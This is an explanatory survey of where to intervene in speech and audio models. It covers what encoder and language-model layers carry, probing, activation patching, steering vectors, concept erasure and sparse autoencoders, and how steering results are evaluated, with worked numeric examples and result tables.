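# Where to intervene in speech and audio models: what each layer carries and how well it can be steered

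## What does it mean to intervene on a layer of a speech model?

Speech and audio models are neural networks that turn sound into text, text into sound, or one sound into another. Most current ones are stacks of layers, which are blocks of similar design that each process the output of the block below. The vectors passed between layers are called activations. Intervening on a layer means changing its activations while the model runs, or changing the weights that compute them, and then observing the effect on the output. Researchers do this to find out what a layer contributes and, increasingly, to get a particular result, such as a recogniser that is more accurate on a particular accent or a synthetic voice that sounds sad. A layer's depth is its position in the stack. Its relative depth is the layer number divided by the number of layers, which allows comparison between stacks of different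 sizes.

### From a waveform to text

Suppose someone takes three seconds to say "My keys are in the car" to Qwen2-Audio, an open model from Alibaba that accepts sound and answers in text. *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model processes the recording. It enters as a waveform with 16,000 values per second, or 48,000 in total. Every 10 milliseconds, a fixed calculation measures the energy in 128 frequency bands over a 25-millisecond window, producing a mel spectrogram of about 300 columns, or frames. The frames go into a speech encoder, the network that turns audio into a sequence of vectors. Qwen2-Audio's encoder began as a copy of the one in Whisper large-v3, OpenAI's speech recogniser, which has 32 layers and vectors of 1,280 numbers according to *Whisper-AuT* (2026). Whisper's opening convolutions halve the number of frames and a pooling step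 halves it again, so the sentence leaves the encoder as 75 vectors, each covering about 40 milliseconds.

A small projector (or adapter) converts these vectors into a form the language model can take as input. *Voxtral* (2025) describes this step for a pair of open models from Mistral AI. Whisper's encoder outputs 50 vectors per second of audio, and the adapter merges every four into one before passing them to the language model. In the smaller Voxtral model, the adapter has 25 million of the 4.7 billion parameters. The merged audio vectors are placed in the input sequence alongside the vectors of any text instruction. The language model runs the whole sequence through its layers, predicts the next piece of text (a token), appends it to the sequence and repeats.

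An encoder joined to a backbone in this way is an audio language model, and it has two stacks of layers. "Layer 14" may mean the fourteenth layer of the encoder, where the vectors represent only audio, or the fourteenth layer of the backbone, where the instruction and the answer so far are also present. Padding in the encoder is a smaller problem. Whisper works on 30-second blocks and pads anything shorter, and Voxtral does the same. For a three-second sentence, nine tenths of the encoder's positions hold padding, so an average over positions mostly reflects silence unless the experimenter excludes the padding.

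### From text to a waveform

An autoregressive speech generator is a language model whose vocabulary includes speech tokens, codes that each stand for a short stretch of sound. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of these models with two versions, one using 25 speech frames per second and the other 12.5. At 25 frames per second, three seconds of speech take 75 predictions, and every layer of the backbone runs for each one. An edit at layer 14 therefore acts on one frame at a time, and it also affects later frames because they depend on earlier ones.

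A diffusion or flow-matching generator starts from random noise as long as the whole utterance and turns it into a spectrogram over a number of steps. (A diffusion network typically learns to predict the noise, and a flow-matching network the direction from noise towards speech.) One example is F5-TTS, which *Position* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists among the systems that brought this approach to high fidelity. The stack processes all frames of the utterance together and runs again at every step. Layer 14 receives almost pure noise early on and almost finished speech at the end, so anyone who edits it must also choose at which steps to do so.

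Many systems combine the two designs. In the 25-token-per-second version of Qwen3-TTS, a language model predicts tokens, a flow-matching network turns them into a spectrogram, and a vocoder turns the spectrogram into a waveform. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) describes the same three parts, with the language model predicting tokens rich in content and the flow-matching model reconstructing acoustic features. A layer number is therefore ambiguous in these systems unless the part is also named. *The Evolving Bottleneck in Speech Generation* (2026) reports that the flow-matching model in Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS receives the language model's continuous internal vectors instead of discrete token embeddings. An edit to the language model that is too weak to change any token can therefore still affect the sound, which it could not do if only tokens were passed on.

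### What a sentence carries

The sentence about the keys carries several kinds of information at once. Acoustic information describes the physical sound, such as how loud the recording is or how much it hisses. Phonetic information identifies the speech sounds, such as the k rather than t at the start of "keys". Lexical information identifies the words, such as "keys" rather than "quays", which sounds the same. Semantic information is the meaning, which stays nearly the same if the sentence is reworded as "I left my keys in the car". Paralinguistic information comes from the voice rather than the words, and includes emotion, age and accent. Ge, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emotion Understanding of Synthesized Speech*, give the example of "Really?", which can express surprise or doubt.

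Different speech tasks need different kinds of information. *Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (Mohamed, Lee and colleagues, 2022) notes that identifying a speaker benefits from a low-level acoustic representation, while translating speech requires a more semantic one. It also notes that a speech recogniser should discard the speaker information that a speaker recogniser needs. These kinds of information are not sharply separated, since pitch can turn a statement into a question and can also make the speaker sound bored. *Beyond Naturalness* (Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues, 2026) classifies pitch by its function, treating pitch that marks a question as prosody, and hence part of the linguistic message, and pitch that conveys mood as paralinguistic.

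### Reading, swapping and erasing

In a transformer, the architecture behind most of these models, a layer adds its output to the vector that it receives and does not replace it:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + f(h(ℓ−1))

Here h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ, and f is what the layer computes, using vectors at other positions as well. The running sum at each position is the residual stream. Because it is a sum, a vector added at layer 14 is still there at layer 20, along with the changes it caused in the outputs of the layers in between.

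A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a property from one layer's activations while the model itself stays fixed. Ge and colleagues ran linear probes on emotion2vec, a widely used emotion recogniser. A probe for whether the speech was human or synthetic reached 99.81% balanced accuracy, while one for emotion reached 59.86%. High probe accuracy shows that the information can be recovered from a layer, but it doesn't show whether later layers use it. Editing a layer may not change a property, even if a probe can easily predict that property from the layer's activations.

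Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define it as overwriting some activations during one run with stored activations from a run on another input. *PatchLens* (2026) gives a text example with three passes. The source prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" leads to "Paris", and the target prompt "The Colosseum is in" leads to "Rome". The third pass runs the Colosseum prompt but replaces the activation at one layer and one position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the prompts in this context. If the answer doesn't move, the relevant information was elsewhere.

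A speech version might patch an angry reading of a sentence into a calm one. But two readings rarely have the same length, and speech isn't already divided into segments, so frame 40 may fall in "keys" in one recording and in "are" in the other. The experimenter has to align the two or work with averages. A causal sweep repeats the same intervention at each layer. The steerable window is the range of layers where the intervention changes the intended property with acceptable side effects.

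*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) defines concept erasure as suppressing one concept in a representation while preserving the rest as far as possible. The standard linear method comes from *LEACE* (2023), which derives the smallest change that leaves no covariance between the activations and the concept's label. With a two-way label, both groups then have the same mean, and no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than one that ignores the activations. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* warns that a nonlinear classifier still may. *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations* (2024) used linear erasure to remove speaker gender from the last layer of speech recognisers built on the encoders wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, just before the step that picks speech symbols. In most cases the error rate changed only slightly. So gender was present in the last layer, but recognition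 there hardly depended on the part that was linearly encoded.

### The steering vector

Steering adds information where erasure removes it. The simple recipe in use today goes back to Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*. They ran a text model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other at a chosen layer, and added the difference while the model continued a different prompt. Later work usually averages over many examples. For a set A that has the property and a set B that lacks it,

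v = mean(h | A) − mean(h | B)

h' = h + αv

where v is the steering vector, h the activation before the edit, h' the activation after it and α the strength.

Real vectors have thousands of entries, but this example uses two. Suppose two angry recordings give the activations (4, 1) and (2, 3) at some layer, and two neutral ones give (1, 2) and (1, 0). The means are (3, 2) and (1, 1), and subtracting the neutral mean from the angry mean gives v = (2, 1). Adding v to the neutral mean therefore gives the angry mean. For a new recording with activation h = (1, 2) and a strength of 1.5, the edited activation is (1, 2) + 1.5 × (2, 1) = (4, 3.5).

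The calculation doesn't separate anger from other differences between the recordings. If the angry recordings happened to be louder and the second number tracked loudness, v would raise loudness as well. Good contrast sets therefore differ in only one respect. In *Steering Speech-Language Models*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) wanted a direction for transcription, so they paired the same audio clips with instructions to transcribe and with instructions to do something else. They assume that differences in speaker, sound and wording then cancel on average.

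### Four choices in every intervention

Steering experiments often differ in several settings at once, which makes their layer numbers hard to compare. Even the way layers are numbered varies. Baroudi and colleagues number the layers' outputs, starting with the embeddings as 0, whereas Turner and colleagues add their vector to a layer's input. The input of layer 14 is the output of layer 13, so the same edit can appear under two numbers.

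We also have to choose which positions receive the vector. In an audio language model, these can be the audio positions, the instruction, the tokens the model is generating, or all of them. Baroudi and colleagues compared steering with and without the audio positions, because changing the vectors there could distort the information about what the speaker said.

Papers report steering strength in different units. In the example above, α = 1.5 moved the activation by 3.35 because v has length 2.24. Some researchers first scale v to length 1, in which case the same α moves the activation by only 1.5, to about (2.34, 2.67). A strength is therefore close to meaningless without its unit. Activations also tend to grow with depth, so the same push tends to be smaller relative to the activation in deeper layers.

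Finally, an intervention can change activations or weights. An activation edit lasts only while someone adds the vector. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and the change stays until someone removes it. A common light form is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains small extra matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged; Baroudi and colleagues used it as their point of comparison. The two kinds of intervention can overlap, since adding a constant vector at every position has the same effect as adding a bias term to that layer's weights. But LoRA usually changes many layers at once, and its effect can vary with the input, unlike that of a constant vector.

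### How to tell whether an intervention worked

Word error rate (WER) is the number of substituted, missing and extra words in a transcript, divided by the number of words in the correct text. If the correct text is "My keys are in the car", the transcript "My bees are in car" has one substitution and one omission against six words, so its WER is 33%. WER directly measures how well a speech recogniser does its task, but it measures generated speech only indirectly. A separate recogniser transcribes the output, and a high WER suggests that the speech has become hard to understand. Yang and colleagues point out that this recogniser also makes mistakes, and that WER counts all words equally, however much they matter. "My keys are in a car" and "My keys are in the bar" both score 17%, though only the second gives the wrong location. They also report that generators optimised for low WER tend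 towards monotone speech. An edit that removed all emotion from a voice could therefore look harmless, or even helpful, if judged by WER alone.

Speaker similarity is the cosine of the angle between the embeddings of two recordings, which are vectors from a network trained to tell speakers apart. Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis*, found that these embeddings mainly capture timbre and pitch range and largely miss rhythm. The researchers also split one person's recordings into a short group and a long group, and measured how well seven embedding models could separate the two. Because the speaker was the same, the error rate should have been 50%, but it was between 30% and 39%. Adding white noise also made a voice score as if it were someone else's. A drop in speaker similarity after steering may therefore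 mean that the voice has changed, or only that the audio has become noisier or the sentence longer.

Automatic naturalness scores come from networks trained to predict listeners' ratings on a five-point scale, the mean opinion score (MOS). Yang and colleagues note that one popular predictor, DNSMOS, was trained on speech-enhancement data, not synthetic speech. Bamgbose and colleagues tested four predictors on 860 synthetic utterances that trained linguists had rated on ten separate qualities, from correct sounds to fitting emotion. The predictors responded more to properties of the signal than to errors within words, and none was reliable across all ten qualities. The scores are also harder to interpret when an intervention steers accent. *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (2026) found that one predictor's scores rose with the speaker's proficiency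 and another's fell.

Emotion-classifier scores are the weakest of these measures, and much of the work on emotional speech depends on them. Ge and colleagues fine-tuned emotion2vec on human recordings and tested it on TESS, a set of acted sentences in seven emotions. Accuracy was 99.64% on human speech but 15.31%, about chance, on synthetic versions of the same sentences, even after annotators removed those without a clear emotion. When they trained it on synthetic speech instead, accuracy was 91.84% on synthetic speech and 15.00% on human speech. Comparing scores before and after an edit within one generator is probably safer than relying on the absolute score, since both samples are synthetic, but artefacts of the edit may still affect the classifier's scores. Measuring similarity between emotion embeddings is not obviously better. *The False Resonance* (2026) found that it did not match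 human preferences and warns that it can give high scores for copying the speaker and the wording.

For these reasons, careful studies report several measures together. *EmoShift* (2026), on steering emotion in synthetic speech, reports WER, speaker similarity, DNSMOS and emotion2vec accuracy, along with separate listener ratings of quality and emotion. Yang and colleagues describe the limits of listener ratings, which vary with the listener and the playback conditions and bunch near the top of the scale once the speech is good.

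## Which layers of a speech encoder carry sound, and which carry words?

Much of the evidence for the usual view that early layers carry sound and late layers carry words comes from wav2vec 2.0, an encoder that Meta trained on recordings without transcripts. The view holds well for the lower half of that network but fails in the top layers, whose content depends on what the network had to predict during training. It describes Whisper only in part.

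### How to measure what a layer holds

A probe's accuracy depends partly on how it is trained, so Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021), in *Layer-Wise Analysis of a Self-Supervised Speech Representation Model*, chose measures that need no trained classifier. They ran audiobook recordings through wav2vec 2.0 and used alignments that mark where each word and each phone (a single speech sound) begins and ends. At each layer, they averaged the frames inside each word to get one vector per word. For phones, they averaged only the middle third of the frames, because the edges of a speech sound blend into its neighbours.

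Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares a layer's vectors with other vectors whose content is known, such as a mel spectrogram for acoustics or GloVe embeddings for meaning. GloVe embeddings come from text and place words of similar meaning close together. CCA finds a weighted sum of the layer's numbers and a weighted sum of the other vector's numbers that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds a second pair of sums uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The score is a weighted average of the correlations, with a maximum of 1. In the larger wav2vec 2.0 models, the score against the mel spectrogram exceeds 0.75 from the fourth convolutional layer to the second transformer layer, so these layers still hold much of what a spectrogram holds. If a single pair of sums correlates at 0.75, each predicts 0.75², or 56%, of the variance in the other.

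Mutual information works with labels. Pasad and colleagues sorted the phone vectors of each layer into 500 clusters and calculated how much the cluster reveals about the phone:

I(phone; cluster) = H(phone) − H(phone | cluster)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With 39 equally common phones, H(phone) is ln 39, or about 3.66, which is roughly the maximum score. If knowing the cluster narrows the phone down to four equally likely candidates, the remaining uncertainty is ln 4, or 1.39, and the score is 3.66 − 1.39 = 2.27. With two candidates, the score is 2.97. For words, the study used 500 labels and 5,000 clusters, so the maximum is about 6.2. A word score of 3 is therefore much further from perfect than a phone score of 3, and only the shapes of the two curves are comparable.

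Word discrimination is closer to a practical task. It treats two recorded words as the same word if the cosine similarity of their vectors is above a threshold, and the score is the average precision as the threshold varies. Over about 2.9 million pairs, the score closely followed the mutual information with word labels.

All three measures use only the frames where a sound or word occurs. Attention moves information between frames, so a falling score may mean that a layer has spread the information over other frames, as Pasad and colleagues point out. An edit confined to the frames of "keys" could then miss some of the layer's information about that word.

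### Up to words and back again

wav2vec 2.0 is trained to pick the right content for each hidden stretch of a recording from among distractors. The Base model has 12 transformer layers and the Large model has 24. In Base, phonetic information peaks around layers 6 and 7, information about word identity follows a similar curve, and similarity to GloVe word embeddings peaks at layers 7 and 8.

The Large model trained on 60,000 hours of speech has two phonetic peaks, at layer 11 and at layers 18–19. Words are easiest to read between these peaks, where phonetic information dips. Word identity is strong from layer 12 to layer 18, and word meaning peaks at layers 14–16. Pasad and colleagues suggest that these layers draw most on context and keep less low-level detail. A Large model trained on 960 hours had no such dip, which suggests that the dip comes from the amount of training data rather than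 the number of layers.

Above these layers, the activations become more similar to the encoder's input again, probably because of the training target. The target for each hidden stretch of audio comes from the convolutional features below the transformer, which are close to a spectrogram. The top layer's output has to match these features, so the network turns its information about words back into a description of sound.

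Fine-tuning results support this explanation. After the Large model was fine-tuned to transcribe, the return to acoustics disappeared and word information rose in layers 19–24. Pasad and colleagues also reset the top layers of Base to random weights before fine-tuning, and these were a better starting point for transcription than the pretrained weights. With ten minutes of transcribed speech, resetting three layers cut WER from 49.0% to 44.1%. With ten hours, resetting one layer cut it from 11.3% to 10.9%.

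At least one of the last two layers usually departs from the trend of the layers below. This difference disappeared when the researchers masked parts of the input, as in training, and measured only the masked parts. What a layer carries can therefore depend on the kind of input as well as on the layer's depth.

### The prediction target explains the return

*Comparative Layer-Wise Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (Pasad, Shi and Livescu, 2022) extended the analysis to eleven models. In models that predict low-level features, such as wav2vec 2.0 and its multilingual relative XLSR-53, the later layers became more similar to the input again. HuBERT and WavLM predict clusters taken from an intermediate layer of an earlier model, and their phonetic and word information was in higher layers. In a network with random weights, the activations barely changed from layer to layer, so the pattern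 comes from training, not the architecture. The later layers of FaST-VGS also became more similar to the input, although it was trained only to match speech to images, and the study does not explain why.

Layers with high CCA scores usually performed well on downstream tasks, so the scores can help in choosing a layer to read from. But recognisers built on layers 22 and 24 of wav2vec 2.0 Large failed to train, even though those layers had a phone score of 0.6.

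The comparison left two explanations open, because the two groups of models differed in their loss function as well as their target. *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0* (Huo and Dunbar, 2025) separated them. HuBERT trains in rounds. In the first round, a network predicts clusters of acoustic features, and in the second, a new network predicts clusters made from a middle layer of the first network. Huo and Dunbar built a version of HuBERT with wav2vec 2.0's loss and trained both it and the original for two rounds.

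The choice of training loss made little difference. After one round of training, both versions behaved like wav2vec 2.0, with a word score that peaked at about 0.6 in layers 6–7 and then fell almost to its starting level. After two rounds, the score peaked at about 0.66 in layer 9 and fell much less. Extra training alone did not have this effect, since the score still fell back in the later layers of a wav2vec 2.0 model trained for as many updates as both rounds combined. Speaker identity was strongest in the final layers after one round but weaker there after two.

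The 2021 explanation was right about the training target, but the form of the loss hardly matters. The evidence comes only from 12-layer models trained on audiobooks. Each recording had a single speaker, which Huo and Dunbar suggest may be one reason HuBERT discards speaker information.

### What Whisper's layers hold

Whisper's encoder has no acoustic target, and its top layer feeds a decoder that writes the transcript, so word information should keep rising through the last layer. *Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2025) probed the 32 encoder layers of Whisper large-v3, averaging each layer's activations over time. To test for word meaning, it synthesised spoken terms from 11 categories, such as fruits, tools and countries, and trained probes to tell two categories apart. Some pairs of categories were already separable at layers 18–21, and average accuracy peaked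 at 85.6% in the last layer.

There is reason for some caution about that figure. The main text gives 66 category pairs and the appendix gives 47, and the appendix describes vectors of 768 numbers, while large-v3's vectors have 1,280. A probe could also separate countries from tools by sound, since many country names end in "-ia" or "-land". Countries were in fact the easiest category, averaging 91.2%.

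Linear probes detected properties of the voice and the recording more accurately in deeper layers, even as words emerged. Accuracy for the speaker's gender rose from 55.5% at the input to 94.6% at layer 25. Accuracy for distinguishing clean recordings from noisy or difficult ones rose from 58.4% to 90.0% at layer 27. Accent accuracy also peaked at a layer in the twenties, but the paper's text reports 97.0% while its appendix lists nothing above 82.5%. Accuracy probably rises because deeper layers combine information from the whole recording, while an early vector varies with each speech sound. The input must contain the information, but a linear probe on an average of the input vectors cannot easily extract it.

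| Encoder | Property | Where it is easiest to read | Relative depth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | Phones | Layers 6–7 of 12 | 0.50–0.58 | Pasad and colleagues |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | Phones | Layers 11 and 18–19 of 24 | 0.46 and 0.75–0.79 | Pasad and colleagues |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | Word identity | Layers 12–18 of 24 | 0.50–0.75 | Pasad and colleagues |
| HuBERT Base, two rounds | Word identity | Layer 9 of 12 | 0.75 | Huo and Dunbar |
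| Whisper large-v3 | Speaker gender | Layer 25 of 32 | 0.78 | Glazer and colleagues |
| Whisper large-v3 | Clean or noisy recording | Layer 27 of 32 | 0.84 | Glazer and colleagues |
| Whisper large-v3 | Word category | Last layer | 1.00 | Glazer and colleagues |

On this common scale, gender and noise peak as deep in Whisper as words do in HuBERT. Early layers are acoustic in that they resemble a spectrogram, but they aren't necessarily the best place to read a property of the sound, and late layers may still carry it.

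Sparse autoencoders give a more detailed view of each layer. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a much larger learned set. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable thing. Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026), in *AudioSAE*, trained one autoencoder for each of the 12 encoder layers of Whisper small and HuBERT Base. Each autoencoder represents an activation of 768 numbers using about 50 of its 6,144 features.

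Some results fit the simple picture. HuBERT had features for whispered speech in layers 1–5 and for laughter in layers 1–6. In Whisper, the type of speech feature changed between layers 6 and 7. The share of features that respond to speech across whole recordings fell from a peak of about 13% to a few per cent, while the share tied to particular moments of speech rose from about 2% to 3.5%.

But individual speech sounds were still present in the last layer, where 92% of frames in Whisper and 89% in HuBERT had at least one active feature with the right phoneme label. This test is lenient because so many features are active at once, but the result suggests that the layer where words are easiest to categorise also represents the sounds that make them up.

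Features from early layers are less reproducible. When Aparin and colleagues retrained HuBERT's autoencoders from a different random start, only 419 of 6,144 features (7%) had a match at layer 1, compared with 4,295 (70%) at layer 10 and 3,164 (51%) at layer 12. The paper's summary that over half the features are stable is therefore true only of the deep layers. Only 180 features in HuBERT's last layer had a counterpart in Whisper's last layer, so two encoders with the same number of layers can have quite different features at the same depth.

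It is also unclear which of Whisper's layers are most abstract. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello, 2026) places the richest linguistic features in the middle layers of speech models, not the last ones. Cheng and colleagues measured each layer's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways its activations vary. In Whisper large, layers with a higher intrinsic dimension were better at predicting the brain activity of people listening to podcasts, with a rank correlation of 0.97 for fMRI. The correlation was 0.90 for WavLM large but −0.14 for the smaller WavLM. These findings may not conflict with those of Glazer and colleagues, who used isolated terms and averaged activations over time, whereas Cheng and colleagues used continuous speech and the activation at the last position.

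### What edits to Whisper changed

Probes can show that a layer contains information, but not whether later layers use it. To test this, Glazer and colleagues built 700 synthetic sentences in which the spoken word is unlikely in context but sounds like a likely one, such as "white lice" for "white rice". Whisper wrote the likely word in 153 of them. The researchers then mixed activations from a recording of white noise into one component of the network at a time, such as an attention block. In 136 of the 153 cases, doing this to at least one component made Whisper write the spoken word. Changing an encoder component worked in 130 cases and changing a decoder component in 126, so most errors could be corrected in either part.

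Surprisingly, noise in the encoder can make a transcript more faithful to the sound. Glazer and colleagues conclude that the encoder already contains expectations about which word is likely, and that the noise disrupts them. The result is suggestive, but a sentence seems to count as a success if any of the many patches worked. The counts also cover the encoder as a whole, so they don't show at which layer the expectations arise.

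Another experiment passed the output of an intermediate encoder layer straight to the decoder, skipping the layers above it. Whisper's layers up to about 22 produced mostly empty text or punctuation. Layers 20 to 27 sometimes produced fluent but wrong text. At layer 26, for example, a recording that began "Yes, I need repose" became "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom". The next layers produced repetition loops, and only the top two gave correct transcripts. The lower layers may still carry the words, because the decoder was trained only on the top layer's output and may be unable to use output from other layers. In Qwen2-Audio, whose encoder began as a copy of the same Whisper encoder, the last five layers all gave accurate transcripts. Its earlier layers repeatedly produced stock phrases, especially "Kids are talking by the door", probably memorised from training data.

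Some of Whisper's failures can be traced to a small part of its decoder. On 102 recordings that sent the model into repetition loops, replacing the output of decoder layer 23's cross-attention (the part that reads from the encoder) with the output from a clean recording fixed 76% of the loops. Changing a single attention head in layer 18 suppressed 78.1%. Edits to self-attention and feed-forward blocks had no measurable effect.

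Erasing information from the encoder involves far more features than reading it. For two-way distinctions such as gender, Aparin and colleagues recovered most of the information from roughly 10 to 150 features, but had to remove about 2,000 to erase it completely. Removing 1,152 features nearly erased the spoken letter "A", while the other vowels stayed recognisable until they had removed more than 27% of all features. In these cases, they tested for erasure with a newly trained classifier, not with Whisper's transcript.

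Whisper sometimes detects speech in noise, even though probes can tell the two apart from its activations. Glazer and colleagues concentrated on sounds that Whisper transcribes as words, and their probes on decoder layers 10–28 still separated speech from other sounds perfectly. In *AudioSAE*, shifting 100 of Whisper's encoder features by 1 each in feature units cut these false detections from 37% to 11% and raised WER on clean speech from 5.1% to 5.5%. Shifting them by 3 nearly eliminated false detections but raised WER to 98.4%. It is unclear which layer was steered, because the main results list the last layer and the appendix lists the eighth. On one of the three noise collections, inserting the autoencoder without steering had already cut false detections from 51% to 36%.

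A follow-up, *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026), compared layers. Classifiers predicted false detections best from the final encoder layers, so the researchers tuned their edits at the last layer and reused the same settings elsewhere. In Whisper small, an ordinary steering vector at 8 times the difference in means reduced false detections from 72.6% to 65.6% at layer 12, the last layer, and to 62.8% at layer 9, even though the settings were tuned at layer 12.

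Steering sparse features gave a different ranking. At layer 12, false detections fell to 14.1%, and WER on clean English rose from 3.5% to 4.5%. At layer 11, false detections fell only to 38.1%. Steering at layer 1 nearly eliminated them but destroyed recognition, with WER reaching 124%. The layer 12 edit also harmed recognition outside English, raising the character error rate on one Chinese test set from 22% to 79%. The autoencoder was trained without Chinese speech, which probably explains part of the damage. Both studies count false detections using Whisper's confidence values rather than its transcripts, so they may misjudge how many invented transcripts a user would see.

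## What happens to tone of voice and to words inside the language model?

Inside the language backbone, the representations of spoken words become similar to those of written text, mostly in the middle layers. Tone of voice usually becomes harder to decode in deeper layers, but estimates of how much of this information is lost range from almost none to almost all. Much of this variation probably comes from how researchers trained their probes. Several models give wrong answers about tone even when a probe can decode it easily, so a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information.

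### Reading an activation as a word

A language model ends with an output matrix that has one row for each token in its vocabulary. The model normalises the last layer's activation, takes its dot product with each row to get a score per token, and converts the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same calculation to an earlier layer:

p(ℓ) = softmax(W · norm(h(ℓ)))

Here h(ℓ) is the activation after layer ℓ, norm is the model's final normalisation and W is the output matrix. Suppose the normalised activation is (2, 1) and the vocabulary has three tokens, whose rows in W are (1, 1) for "keys", (1, −1) for "bees" and (−1, 0) for a speech token. Multiplying by W gives scores of 3, 1 and −2, which the softmax turns into probabilities of 88%, 12% and under 1%. "Keys" is already the most likely token at this layer, although the model has more layers to run.

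Unlike a probe, the logit lens needs no training. It works because every layer adds to the same residual stream, so the output matrix can often decode activations from the middle layers. But a layer can also hold information in a form the matrix can't decode, so a word may be present even if the logit lens doesn't find it.

### Spoken words become readable as text

*Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (Sternberg, Maimon and Adi, 2026) applies the logit lens to models that take in and produce speech tokens. Each of the 500 speech tokens stands for a cluster of HuBERT-style features. The training data interleaves these tokens with text, so a sequence might give "My keys are" as text and "in the car" as speech tokens. Each word appears in only one form, and the model learns only to predict the next token, with no training in transcription.

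In a 28-layer model built on Llama 3.2 3B, speech tokens get most of the probability in layers 0–2, text tokens in layers 2–25, and speech tokens again in layers 26–28. The pattern remained when the researchers counted only the 200 most probable tokens. This check matters because the vocabulary has far more text tokens than speech tokens, so even an uninformative activation might favour text.

To see whether this was the right text, they synthesised 282 short spoken prompts, such as "The capital of France is". They counted a word as recovered if its first text token was among the ten most probable at any layer and any position within the spoken word. The logit lens recovered 62% of words, or 37% when the token had to be the most probable. A second method, which compares each activation with the model's average activations for written words, recovered 68%, and a linear probe recovered 88%.

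This measure is lenient. A typical word covers six speech tokens, each with 29 sets of activations, and each set yields ten candidates, so the right word has about 1,740 chances to appear. For each target word, Sternberg and colleagues therefore scored 20 other words of similar frequency in the same way. The comparison with written words recovered only 15% of these other words, and the probe 9%. The logit lens recovered 34% of the spoken words from their last position alone and 9% from their first, when most of the word is still to come. On 2,100 natural recordings from seven collections, it recovered 72% of words when a match at any position counted.

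Words sometimes build up as the sound arrives. "Kingdom" first appears as "king" and "Pakistan" as "pack", while "lime" wrongly ends up as "line". The same layers contain guesses about what comes next. After "The capital of the United Kingdom is", "London" becomes readable although nobody has said it. The logit lens recovered 24% of next words and 42% of such final answers. An edit to these layers could therefore change the expected continuation as well as the words already spoken.

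The researchers also trained versions of the Llama model from different starting points and on different data:

| Starting point | Training data | Spoken words recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained text model | One third interleaved | 49% |
| Pretrained text model | Two thirds interleaved | 49% |
| Pretrained text model | Five sixths interleaved | 3% |
| Pretrained text model | Speech and text, not interleaved | 4% |
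| Pretrained text model | Speech only | 0.2% |
| Random weights | One third interleaved | 2% |
| Random weights | Speech and text, not interleaved | 6% |

So the effect needs both text pretraining and interleaved data. It is unclear why it almost vanishes at five sixths, but the researchers suggest that the model then sees too little pure speech or pure text. Models with more recoverable words also tended to choose the right fact more often in spoken tests (rank correlation 0.70). But Sternberg and colleagues didn't intervene on the models, and they point out that their results don't show that the model uses the words.

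### Do the answers depend on those words?

A cascade is a speech recogniser followed by a separate language model that receives only the transcript. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) tested whether audio language models work like cascades inside. Billa compared Ultravox, an open model from Fixie AI built on Llama 3.1 8B, with a cascade of Whisper and the same Llama model. When sorting spoken news into four topics, the two systems agreed almost perfectly (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.93). When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its own matched cascade, with a kappa of 0.54 to 0.85 across three tasks that can be done from the words alone.

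The logit lens finds text later in these models than in the interleaved ones. At layer 16, only about 1% of the tokens it decodes appear in the correct transcript. The share reaches 34% at layer 31, the last layer, in Ultravox and peaks at 23% at layer 28 in Qwen2-Audio. These models answer in text, which is probably why their last layers don't return to speech. Billa then gave the text decoded from Ultravox's last layer to a second copy of Llama. On identifying news topics, which takes only a few recovered keywords, the copy scored 88.1%, compared with 86.7% for Ultravox itself. On judging whether a film review is positive or negative, where losing one "not" can reverse the meaning, the copy scored 51.3%, about chance, compared with 84.2% for Ultravox.

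The erasure experiment directly tests whether the model needs text-like information. Billa labelled activations by the first word of the utterance and used LEACE, the linear erasure method, to find the 159 dimensions that predict this label. The model then performed each task with these dimensions removed at nine layers at once, from layer 0 to layer 31. Billa repeated the test with four other erasure targets: the characters in each frame, overall character counts, pitch and energy, and random dimensions. The table gives percentage accuracy on news topics, film reviews and emotion in television dialogue.

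| What was erased | Dimensions | Ultravox: topic | Ultravox: review | Ultravox: emotion | Qwen2-Audio: topic | Qwen2-Audio: review | Qwen2-Audio: emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 82.9 | 86.1 | 40.8 | 80.6 | 83.0 | 43.5 |
| First word | 159 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Characters, frame by frame | 49 | 9.0 | 63.8 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Character counts | 48 | 5.9 | 19.4 | 3.1 | 20.1 | 35.5 | 4.1 |
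| Pitch and energy | 2 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 37.7 | 75.1 | 79.1 | 25.5 |
| Random | 159 | 78.9 | 84.6 | 18.9 | 74.0 | 79.5 | 19.1 |

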